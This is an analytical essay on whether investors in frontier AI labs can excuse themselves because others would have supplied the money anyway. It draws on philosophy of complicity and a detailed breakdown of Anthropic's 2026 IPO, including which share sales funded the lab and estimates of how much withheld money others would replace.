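# "Someone Else Would Have Funded It": Judging the Replaceability Defence for Investors in Frontier AI Labs

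## What the defence claims and which investors use it

Investors use the replaceability defence to answer moral criticism. They claim that they are not responsible, or are less responsible, for what a company does with their money, because others would have supplied the same money if they had not. Weapons scientists and defenders of arms sales argued this way long before anyone could buy shares in a frontier AI lab, a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability.

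Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has given a short version of this defence. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, he also led the first funding round of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, in 2021. In 2025, on the online forum LessWrong, he addressed a question he often hears about why he invests in AI if it worries him. Part of his answer was that prominent AI founders "have no trouble raising funds". He thought that in most of the ways things could have gone, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start.

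People with far less money make similar claims. In *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked why people buy shares in AI companies they consider harmful. The reply was that a buyer on the stock exchange pays another shareholder, not the company. A contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* argued that someone whose sale cannot move the share price by a cent can hardly affect what Microsoft is able to do. *ashl's Shortform* disputes another version of the defence, that the big technology companies hold enough cash to pay for their AI plans whatever happens to their share price.

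All of these people conclude that the company would have done the same without them, but for different reasons. Tallinn argues that others would invest in his place. The rest argue either that the money never reaches the company or that the company does not need it. Only Tallinn's argument is replaceability in the strict sense, and evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

### The argument, premise by premise

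Written out in full, the defence looks like this:

1. Had I not invested, others would have supplied the money.
2. So the lab would have done the same things.
3. A person answers only for the differences he makes.
4. So I do not answer for what the lab does.

Lines 1 and 2 are factual, line 3 is moral, and line 4 is the conclusion. Although line 2 contains the word "so", it does not follow from line 1 alone. The replacement money also has to arrive in time, on similar terms, and from people who want similar things from the lab. In Tallinn's own account, he was sure that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, but he also thought that its founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right about both, the lab might have turned out differently with other investors, even though the money was replaceable.

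Line 1 is about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the investor had not invested. Nobody can observe that, so anyone who asserts line 1 is estimating, however confident they sound.

Two other terms help clarify what is being estimated. A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Each vote for a winning candidate is pivotal if she wins by one vote, but not if she wins by two hundred. Additionality is the extent to which an investment gives a company something it would otherwise have lacked. Unlike being pivotal, it comes in degrees. If a lab takes $10 million from an investor and could have raised $9 million of that elsewhere, the additionality is $1 million. Whether that $1 million was pivotal depends on which outcome is being considered. The lab would probably have opened without it, but might have been able to rent fewer chips in its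 first year.

The philosopher Andrew Chignell sets out the principle behind the defence's moral premise in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*. Under this principle, an act is wrong only if its causal consequences are worse than those of some readily available alternative. Chignell's example is a shopper called Oppy, who believes that factory farming is wrong. Oppy learns that restaurants and their suppliers order chickens in such large lots that buying his own chicken sandwich almost certainly changes nothing, and he concludes that he may buy it. An investor who thinks it wrong to build a dangerous AI system, but not wrong for him to help pay for it, is reasoning as Oppy does.

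The principle excuses investors less often than it seems to. It compares an act with any alternative that was readily available, and a person with $10 million has alternatives besides leaving it in the bank, such as paying for safety research. If that would have gone better, the principle does not excuse the investment, even if other investors would have replaced every dollar.

Many people still reject the principle. It belongs to act consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Some philosophers whom Chignell cites think that theories of rights face the same problem, since a purchase that almost surely changes nothing almost surely violates nobody's rights. But one can also object to complicity in a wrong, profiting from it, or being one of its joint causes, and none of those objections depends on making a causal difference. Tallinn himself accepted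 that the criticism of him was fair if one asks which policy people like him should follow, rather than what his single act changed.

### How strong a version, and what it is supposed to prove

The defence has three versions, which differ in strength. If an investor withholds $10 million from a lab, the replacement rate, r, is the fraction of that money that other investors would supply instead.

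- Under full replacement, r is 1. The lab gets its $10 million from someone else and carries on as before.
- Under partial replacement, r is lower. At an r of 0.9 the lab ends up $1 million short.
- Under worse replacement, the lab gets the full $10 million, but from someone who will press it to move faster or take less care.

Investors also draw three different conclusions from the defence, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing. The weakest is that nobody should blame the investor for the lab's conduct. A stronger one is that he may invest. He has yet to make that decision, so the claim has to hold despite his uncertainty about what other people will do. The strongest is that he has a positive reason to invest, because the world is better off with his money in the lab than out of it.

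If the moral premise holds, full replacement means the investor is not responsible for what the lab does. The investment is still permissible only if it does no harm in other ways. Full replacement also gives him no reason to invest, because money that changes nothing at the lab cannot improve it. Any reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as what he does with the profits. Partial replacement reduces his responsibility but does not remove it. At an r of 0.9, he is still responsible for the effect of the million that no one else would have supplied.

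Only the "worse replacement" version of the defence, which claims that another investor would have behaved worse, could give someone a reason to invest for the lab's sake. Tallinn had this version in mind when he told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". It is also the hardest version to establish, because the investor has to know who would have taken their place and how that person would have behaved.

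Investors who claim full replacement rarely mention that if their money made no difference to the harm a lab does, it made no difference to the good either. They cannot use this defence when the lab causes a disaster and also take credit when it cures a disease.

### Glover's scientist and Williams's chemist

The philosophical discussion goes back to Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a police torturer, since there will always be another applicant for those jobs. But he also thinks the excuse is very hard to refute, especially for people who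 judge decisions by their consequences.

Glover separates the scientist's excuse from the plea that one's contribution is too small to matter. He answers the plea of smallness with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, they return and each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so no villager could notice what any one bandit took, but every villager still goes without lunch. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor causes his fraction of it, even if nobody could perceive that fraction. This counts against a small shareholder who says his stake is too small to matter. It does not answer Tallinn, because Glover's story has no reserve bandit waiting to take the beans if one of the hundred goes home.

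Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help in the scientist's case. A fair description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and with that included, the question tends to lead to the same answer as before. He therefore needs a different argument for this case.

Glover finds side effects a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for useful research instead. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, he may lose some of his honesty or self-respect. Glover thinks that such effects normally count against taking the job, but he admits that they cannot settle every case. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects,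 accepting might still be better on balance. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes from a Pomona College ethics class, raises an objection that this accounting omits, which is that it may be unfair not to do one's part even when nobody else is worse off for it.

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams described a harder case. George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he declines, the post will go to a more zealous man without such qualms. A utilitarian, who wants the best total result, has to advise George to take it. Williams thought that this advice treats the commitments George has built his life around as one more item in a sum, and that we cannot ask a person to see his own life that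 way.

Glover's scientist is an example of full replacement, and George of worse replacement. Investors who hope to keep careless investors out of a lab are in George's position, except that they may become very rich, while he expects to be miserable in the job.

### Why anyone needs the excuse

Investors need a defence only if their investment might do harm, and in this industry some of the warnings of harm come from the companies themselves. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to buyers before first selling shares to the public. In it, the company reports concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that some of those concerns come from within Anthropic. As *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential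 risks to humanity”* (DMNews, 2026) reports, the warning applies if developers and operators lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, but that may reflect legal caution, since lawyers have good reason to list too many risks and little reason to list too few. The remarks of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are harder to explain that way. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, which, as Mint reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, included the destabilising of whole societies and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence. Nolan reports his estimate as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity, which may be too narrow a reading. Even on the broader reading, 25% is an extraordinary figure for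 a chief executive to give about his own line of business.

Leaders of rival labs have made similar but less formal statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI) echoed Amodei's recent call to slow frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. OpenAI's lawyers may soon face the same drafting problem as Anthropic's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the firms working on both listings and included an extinction clause drafted by its journalists.

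Others think the fears are overblown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called them a "distraction", and President Trump has called them a "hoax". Anthropic replies that the benefits are worth pursuing and that a careful company should be among those pursuing them. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company expects leaps in curing diseases and higher productivity in every sector. When Amodei gave his 25% estimate, he also gave a 75% chance that things go very well. An investor who finds this convincing does not need the replaceability defence, provided the lab is as good as he believes. The defence is for an investor who grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the lab may do serious harm.

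### Four test investors

The defence can be sound for one investor and hopeless for another, so it helps to consider specific investors. The four below are invented.

| Investor | Stake | The defence in its natural form |
|---|---|---|
| The early backer | $10 million in a lab's first funding round, 2021 | "Venture capital firms would have taken my place." |
| The IPO subscriber | $1 million of new shares in an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), November 2026 | "Another buyer would have taken my shares." |
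| The market buyer | $10,000 of shares bought on the stock exchange | "I paid another shareholder, and the lab got nothing." |
| The index holder | A pension fund that owns the shares because they belong to an index it follows | "We never chose this lab, and if we sold, someone else would hold the shares." |

Anthropic's first round raised $124 million at a valuation of about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit, so a backer with $10 million would have supplied 8% of the round. The IPO subscriber, paying the offer price of $83, gets about 12,000 of the 980 million shares that the company sold, or roughly one in 81,000. The market buyer, paying the first day's closing price of $97.17, gets about 103 shares from whoever was selling.

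The four investors also differ in what "had I not invested" means. The early backer would have turned the founders down, and the founders would have approached the next investor on their list. The IPO subscriber and the market buyer would have placed no order. The pension fund made no separate decision about the lab. To stay out, it would have had to drop the index, ask for a version that excludes the lab, or sell the lab's shares as soon as it bought them to track the index. These alternatives may have different effects.

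## Tracing whether the money reaches the lab

Before estimating how much of an investor's money others would have replaced, it is worth checking whether the lab received any of it. In the primary market, a company sells newly issued shares or debt and keeps the proceeds. In the secondary market, investors sell existing shares to one another, and the seller keeps the proceeds. The buyer gets the same kind of share either way.

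FTX's stake in Anthropic passed through both markets. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had invested in the lab in 2021, and that money went to Anthropic. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake, roughly 8% of the company, to institutional buyers to raise cash for FTX's creditors. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) gives a reported price of $884 million, which may leave out a later sale of the remainder. Anthropic got none of this money, so buyers accused of financing the lab could have correctly answered that they had paid FTX's creditors.

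### Who gets paid in each kind of deal

| Deal | Who receives the cash |
|---|---|
| Private funding round | The lab, for the new shares it issues |
| Public offering | The lab for new shares, existing holders for any they sell |
| Private placement | The lab |
| Convertible notes | The lab, when the investor makes the loan |
| Employee tender offer | Staff and other holders who sell |
| Special purpose vehicle | Depends on what the vehicle buys |
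| Purchase on the exchange | The selling shareholder |
| Index fund | Whoever sells shares to the fund |

Private rounds are the simplest case. GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025) reports that the lab raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, including the new money. But headline totals can include money promised earlier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion* reports that Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. Some promised money may never arrive. Smalera describes an Amazon deal that brought $5 billion at once, with up to $20 billion more to follow if the companies reached certain commercial milestones.

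In a private placement, a company sells new shares to a few chosen buyers. Anthropic sold about $26 billion of shares this way alongside its public offering, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) lists the seven technology companies that bought them. Libnanews' *Anthropic expects 104.8 billion net of two operations* reports that Google's $10 billion purchase drew on an earlier commitment. Some of the cash will return to the buyers, since Anthropic has large contracts with Google, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom.

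Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares. The lab gets the money when it borrows and nothing more when the lender converts. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic this way between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. As the lab becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the lab has to record the increase as a loss even though it hasn't spent any money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to such increases in the value of notes and similar instruments.

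In an employee tender offer, buyers offer staff and other holders a set price for their shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that holders sold about 180 million Anthropic shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. The buyers were outside investors, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in Techmeme's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, so the money went to the sellers rather than to Anthropic. If a lab buys the shares itself, it spends its own cash. Anthropic did this in June 2025, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, received $1.15 million each.

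A special purpose vehicle is a company set up for one transaction, often so that several investors can hold a stake together. The lab gets the money if the vehicle buys new shares in a funding round, but if the vehicle buys shares from an existing holder, the money goes to that holder. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that some holders were marketing their Anthropic stakes through such vehicles around the time of the offering. An investor who is offered a share in a vehicle should therefore ask who is selling to the vehicle.

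Vehicles can also supply a lab with something other than cash. Smalera describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, still unconfirmed in early June 2026, in which a vehicle would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders' money would go to Google, but Anthropic would get the use of the chips, so the lenders would have helped the lab even though they hadn't paid it.

### The split in Anthropic's offering

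Anthropic's November 2026 offering included both new shares and shares sold by existing stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that the company would receive nothing from the stockholders' sales, but it left the share numbers blank. Anthropic supplied them when it set the price, in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The sellers were the seven co-founders. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, and the total of 23,648,646 is exactly the number of stockholders' shares in the offering.

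| Shares sold at $83 | Number | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the base offering | 956,351,354 | $79.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Co-founders' shares | 23,648,646 | $1.96 billion | The co-founders |
| Extra new shares | 147,000,000 | $12.20 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,127,000,000 | $93.54 billion | |

Anthropic received 97.6 cents of each dollar in the base offering, and its founders received 2.4 cents. Libnanews gives the same split from the final prospectus and estimates that the lab kept about $78.8 billion after bank commissions and other costs. Press reports sometimes fail to separate the two parts. Asianet Newsable described the entire $81.34 billion as a fresh issue, although its own table put the new shares at $79.4 billion. The mistake is small here, but it would be serious in an offering where existing holders sold most of the shares.

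The averages slightly understate how much additional demand helped the lab. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that Anthropic first planned to sell 801.4 million shares and the founders 23.6 million. When Anthropic enlarged the offering, it added about 155 million new shares and the founders did not sell more, so all the money from the enlargement went to the company.

The extra 147 million shares came from a "greenshoe" option. The underwriters, the banks that run an offering, sell more shares than the base offering contains and then have to obtain the extra ones. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO bank closed position meant to stabilize stock* explains that they can buy these from the company at the offer price or from other shareholders on the exchange. Buying on the exchange is cheaper if the shares fall below the offer price, and it also supports the price, but if the shares rise, it is cheaper to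 buy from the company. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, and Morgan Stanley bought all 147 million from the company at the offer price of $83.

People who bought shares on the exchange that day paid Anthropic nothing, but together they helped keep the price above $83, which gave the banks a reason to send Anthropic another $12.2 billion. If the price had fallen below $83, much of that money might have gone to shareholders selling on the exchange.

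Money that reaches a lab may stay in its account for a while. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and, at the end of June 2026, held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company has spent very little money. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Suppliers are more likely to accept promises on that scale from a company with a lot of cash, so a subscriber's million can be useful before the lab spends it.

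### How trading between investors still affects a lab

Not every share purchase funds the lab, as the FTX sale shows, but a purchase that pays another shareholder can still affect the lab. Trading between investors sets the share price and lets holders turn their shares into cash, and a lab can benefit from both in five main ways.

Suppose a lab wants to pay an engineer $1 million in shares. At $83 a share, it hands over about 12,000. If the price halves, it has to either hand over about 24,000, which leaves every other shareholder with a smaller part of the company, or make up the difference in cash. Staff who already hold shares also have less to lose by leaving.

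Anthropic relies heavily on stock-based pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that this pay rose to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $286 million a year earlier, and that the company had yet to record $26.8 billion in costs for existing awards. Based on figures in Financial Express, about three quarters of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay came in shares and options. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) lists another 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants. With that many shares, each $1 rise in the share price adds about $2 billion to the value of the stock the lab can offer its staff.

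Employees' ability to sell their shares also matters, because they can't pay a mortgage with shares that nobody will buy. The April tender offer let staff sell before the listing, though according to Techmeme's summary, investors had wanted $6 billion of shares and many employees preferred to keep theirs.

A higher share price also raises the cash a lab spends on taxes when it delivers shares to staff. Libnanews reports that Anthropic expected to spend about $4.3 billion on such taxes for certain staff shares, an estimate based on the offer price. This cost offsets some of the benefit, but it is small compared with the value of the shares available for pay.

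**Acquisitions.** A lab can buy another company with its own shares, and it needs fewer of them when its share price is higher. A $1 billion purchase would take about 12.0 million Anthropic shares at $83 and 10.3 million at $97.17. This could become important, but Libnanews reports that Anthropic had no significant commitment to an acquisition as of its final prospectus.

Once a company is listed, buyers of new shares will rarely pay much more than the market price. Freedom Bunker puts the price in Anthropic's May 2026 round at $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later share split. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 170 million shares at that price, or about 120 million at $83.

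New investors may learn less from secondary prices before a listing. The April tender offer valued Anthropic at $350 billion. Smalera gives the February valuation as $380 billion, including the $30 billion raised, so the tender seems to have used the valuation from just before that money arrived. The tender price was a poor guide to the next round, in May, when investors valued the company at $965 billion.

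**Debt.** Lenders worry less about a company that could repay them by selling valuable shares. Buyers of convertible notes may also accept less interest if they expect the shares to rise. In Anthropic's case, suppliers do much of the relevant borrowing. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes the company's warning that computing capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if its partners' financing became more expensive. A fall in Anthropic's share price could worry the suppliers' lenders, but so could many other things, so this effect is hard to trace.

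**Early investors' confidence.** Someone who funds a new lab usually hopes to sell the stake later. If he expects plenty of buyers, he can accept more risk or pay a higher initial price. The expectation of purchases in 2026 could therefore have led someone to invest in 2021, though the purchases themselves could not. Today's purchases can also encourage people now deciding whether to fund other labs, an effect an investor will miss if he looks only at the lab whose shares he bought. CNA reports that Anthropic's strong debut raised hopes that other AI companies could list, although a fall in technology shares soon tested that optimism.

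The effect on pay is probably the strongest and most constant of the five for a lab like Anthropic, because it keeps hiring and granting shares whether or not it is raising money. The price of the next share issue matters a great deal when a lab raises money often, as Anthropic did in February, May and November 2026, but less while it has a large reserve. Even the strong effects depend on a purchase changing the share price, or other people's expectations of it, and one small order may do neither.

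### Where the four test investors stand

The early backer's $10 million all went to the lab, because a first funding round has no earlier investors to buy out. The lab had little other money at the time. He cannot say he merely paid another shareholder, so his defence depends on whether someone else would have invested. If he sells his stake now, the buyer's money will go to him rather than to the lab.

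On the final numbers, about $979,000 of the IPO subscriber's $1 million went to Anthropic and $21,000 to its founders, before the banks' commission. She could not have avoided this split by asking for only new shares, because the offering did not separate them from the founders' shares. Since most of her money reached the lab, she too needs to rely on the replaceability defence.

The market buyer is right that none of his $10,000 went to the lab. His seller may have been an employee, since The Tech Portal reports that most staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. In that case he played a tiny part in turning the lab's shares into wages. Or the seller may have bought in the offering at $83. She would then have recovered the $8,549 she paid for his 103 shares and made about $1,460 on top, while the money from the offering stayed with Anthropic and the founders. People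 who subscribe to sell quickly depend on buyers like him as a group, but his own order is about one part in 110 million of the company's value of about $1.1 trillion.

The index holder's money also goes to other shareholders if its fund buys on the exchange after the lab joins the index. The difference is that this demand is predictable. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, a widely followed index of large companies, after 15 trading days. A subscriber in November could therefore hope to sell to index funds within weeks, even though those funds had paid the lab nothing. The pension fund should also check whether it has money with a venture capital firm that joined one of the lab's private rounds. If so, some of its money did reach the lab.

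## Estimating how much withheld money others would replace

The early backer and the IPO subscriber both need the first premise of the defence, that others would have supplied the money if they had not. Strong demand from investors is evidence for that premise, but it doesn't show how much of the money others would have supplied. Economists can estimate that amount with the same reasoning they use to work out how buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax.

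### A formula for the replacement rate

To raise capital, a lab has to offer investors a return, mostly by selling shares cheaply enough that buyers expect a profit. The formula uses two elasticities, s and d, which measure how strongly the supply of money and the demand for it respond to that return. If the return rises by 1%, other investors offer s% more money, and the lab seeks d% less because money has become more expensive.

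Suppose an investor withholds a sum W from a lab that planned to raise K. At the old return, the lab is W short, so it has to improve its offer until the gap closes. Say the return has risen by x% by then. Other investors have added s × x% of K, and the lab has decided to do without d × x% of K. Together these two amounts make up W. The share that others supply is therefore

r = s / (s + d)

and the lab loses the rest, d / (s + d) of each withheld dollar.

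In both of the following invented cases, a lab plans to raise $10 billion at an expected return of 15% a year, and one investor withholds $100 million.

| | s = 9.5, d = 0.5 | s = 2, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New return the lab must offer | 15.015% | 15.06% |
| Extra money from other investors | $95 million | $80 million |
| Money the lab goes without | $5 million | $20 million |
| Replacement rate (r) | 0.95 | 0.8 |

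A lab loses four times as much at a replacement rate of 0.8 as at 0.95, though the two rates sound similar. An investor who says "nearly all of it would have been replaced" should therefore estimate the rate.

Full replacement requires either that s is enormous or that d is zero. If d is zero, the lab will accept whatever terms it can get to raise its target sum, so it ends up with the same amount of money but may have to give up more of the company.

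Under the formula, others completely replace the market buyer and the index holder as owners, because the shares these two investors would have bought already exist and somebody has to own every one of them. Their absence can show up only in the share price.

The formula works best for small sums, because the investors most willing to step in do so first. It also assumes that people respond only to the return. If others would have followed the investor out of the deal, the formula overstates r. Both s and d are hard to measure for a frontier lab, because it raises money a few times a year at most and a lot of news comes out between rounds.

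### What the orders for Anthropic's shares show

Anthropic's November 2026 offering is about the best evidence a defender could have that investors' money is abundant. According to reports collected in *Anthropic’s IPO draws more demand than SpaceX’s ahead of Thursday’s debut* (Dina, 2026), investors had asked for about twice the available shares by the end of 10 November, the first day of marketing, six times by 12 November and nearly seven times by 15 November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* puts the orders at roughly $500 billion, about six times what the offering raised. This multiple is lower than the one for 15 November because Anthropic enlarged the offering before setting the price.

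When a deal is this oversubscribed, meaning investors have ordered far more shares than are on offer, the banks ration the shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reports that bankers told investors that existing backers would come first and that some buyers would get less than they expected. If the IPO subscriber had stayed away, the banks would have given her roughly 12,000 shares to one of these buyers at the same $83, and the lab would not have had to improve its terms. For her single order, r is indistinguishable from 1.

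Each of her fellow subscribers can make the same claim, but it doesn't hold for all of them combined. Anthropic first planned to offer 825 million shares, including some sold by its founders, at $70 to $78 each. After seeing the orders, it increased the offering to 980 million shares at $83. The new shares raised $79.4 billion for the company before fees, compared with $59.3 billion under the original plan at the middle of the price range. About $12.9 billion of the extra $20.1 billion came from selling more shares, and $7.2 billion came from the higher price.

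The company's own estimates made the same jump. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic first expected the offering and the accompanying private placement to raise $84.6 billion after fees. Libnanews later reported an expected total of $104.8 billion.

Some of that increase may have been planned. The Straits Times points out that companies sometimes set cautious terms at the start because they expect strong demand to push them up. The orders very likely contributed too. A $1 million order was one part in 500,000 of the total and almost certainly changed neither the price nor the number of shares, but together the orders probably put billions of dollars into the lab.

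The enlargement is also evidence about d. Anthropic sold 19% more new shares once it could get a better price, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab raises a fixed sum regardless of price. The enlargement doesn't give a value for d, because nobody knows what return the buyers expected before or after the change.

### Why order books overstate demand

Investors who expect rationing order more shares than they want. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a seventh of its order has good reason to ask for $700 million. If every fund did this, and orders came to seven times the shares on offer, the funds would actually want only as many shares as were on offer.

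Some investors who ordered shares did not plan to keep them. According to The Straits Times, some were offering parts of their expected allocations to other would-be buyers, which earned them fees and reduced their risk. If those buyers had also placed orders, the banks counted the same demand twice. The Tech Portal reports that unofficial trading before the debut pointed to an opening price of $100 to $107. An investor who expected that price would want shares at $83 even if he thought they were worth only $70. The lab can spend his money, but he would not buy at $100.

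Other demand does not increase when the return improves. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* cites an estimate by Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, that index funds would account for about 28% of the shares offered. These funds buy the amount their index requires, even if another investor withdraws and the return improves, so they add to total demand without adding to s.

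Dina reports that the banks also refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of American rules on defence trade. Those institutions' money therefore could not replace what other investors withheld.

Orders placed before the share price is final don't commit investors to pay that price, so an offering can be postponed even when orders far exceed the shares available. Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026) cites a Reuters report that investors had ordered about four times the shares that Oura, a smart ring maker, was offering. Oura postponed the sale on 29 September, the day it was due to set a price, because it could not agree with investors on what the company was worth.

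This does little to help a critic of the IPO subscriber, because even if five sixths of the $500 billion was padding, the rest would have covered the whole offering. Padding matters more when many investors withdraw together. Others could have replaced about $420 billion of withdrawn orders at $83 if all the orders were real, but only about $80 billion if real demand was $160 billion.

### How the supply of money varied from 2021 to 2026

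The early backer can't use the 2026 order book to show that others would have replaced his money. He invested five years earlier, when the lab had no product to sell and its whole first round came to $124 million. Besides Tallinn, the backers named by Anthropic (2021) included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Amodei said at the time that the company expected to focus on research for the time being.

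Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the next round, and Anthropic named five other participants. Two worked at Bankman-Fried's companies, and the other three, including Tallinn, had invested in the first round. The circle may have been this small because few others were willing to pay for large experiments with no product in sight. Or plenty may have been willing, as Tallinn believes, and the founders preferred people who shared their aims. We can't tell which from a list of investors, because it leaves out everyone who was turned down or never asked.

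The early backer has no order book to help him settle on a single value of r, so he should work with a range. If r was 0.95, the lab would have been $500,000 short without his $10 million. At 0.8 it would have been $2 million short, and at 0.5 it would have been $5 million short, or 4% of the round.

In July 2025, when Anthropic was raising billions, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a message to staff obtained by Wired that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would enrich dictators. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) describes this as a reversal of the company's earlier position. According to The Decoder, Amodei thought there was easily $100 billion or more of capital in the Middle East, and that "without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

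This is evidence against full replacement. If other investors would have supplied the same money on the same terms, Amodei had no reason to accept a downside he openly disliked. He was defending an unpopular decision to his own employees, so he may have exaggerated the need. He was also talking about a very large sum, and a lab that could not have replaced $100 billion in July 2025 might still have easily replaced $10 million.

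Anthropic raised its $65 billion in May 2026, but OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, and its rounds had usually exceeded their targets since it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that in September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and found too few investors. It cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and gave investors more time. The round was still open on 1 December. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* adds that some advisers had noticed an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients.

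OpenAI also moved its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027, but the reason is disputed. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman has since said that the company delayed to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). TechCentral.ie connects the delay to pressure from Anthropic's listing. If Altman's explanation is right, the delay is not evidence that money was short. The unfinished private round is better evidence of a shortage.

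An investor who turned OpenAI down that November could not claim that rationed buyers were waiting to take his place. The company would have had to replace him by offering better terms, which is the situation the formula describes. His r could still have been fairly high. OpenAI is spending billions of dollars a month, so it may be reluctant to forgo money just because the terms are poor, and a low d raises r. On the other hand, it had already lowered its target by a third.

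Conditions were worse for smaller companies. Huxiu counts at least four AI-related companies that postponed or withdrew listings between mid-September and mid-October. One was Firmus, an Australian data-centre company with Nvidia as a shareholder and OpenAI and Meta as customers. It considered cutting its share price from A$11 to A$8.25 and still could not find enough buyers. Goswami (2026) had noted in September, in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, that the main AI investments were holding up while smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile.

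In October, investors also lost confidence in CoreWeave, an indebted company that rents out computing power. CNA's *Why CoreWeave is in the crosshairs of the AI scare* reports that the yield on its 2030 bonds jumped to nearly 16%, and quotes a hedge fund manager who said that "capital is no longer free". His fund was betting against CoreWeave's bonds, so he had an interest in saying this, but the yield is evidence apart from his opinion. None of these companies is a frontier lab, but they show that investors eager to fund one AI company in November may have refused another in October. "Capital is plentiful" is therefore too general a claim to support any particular value of r.

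### What extra money buys a lab with $131.8 billion

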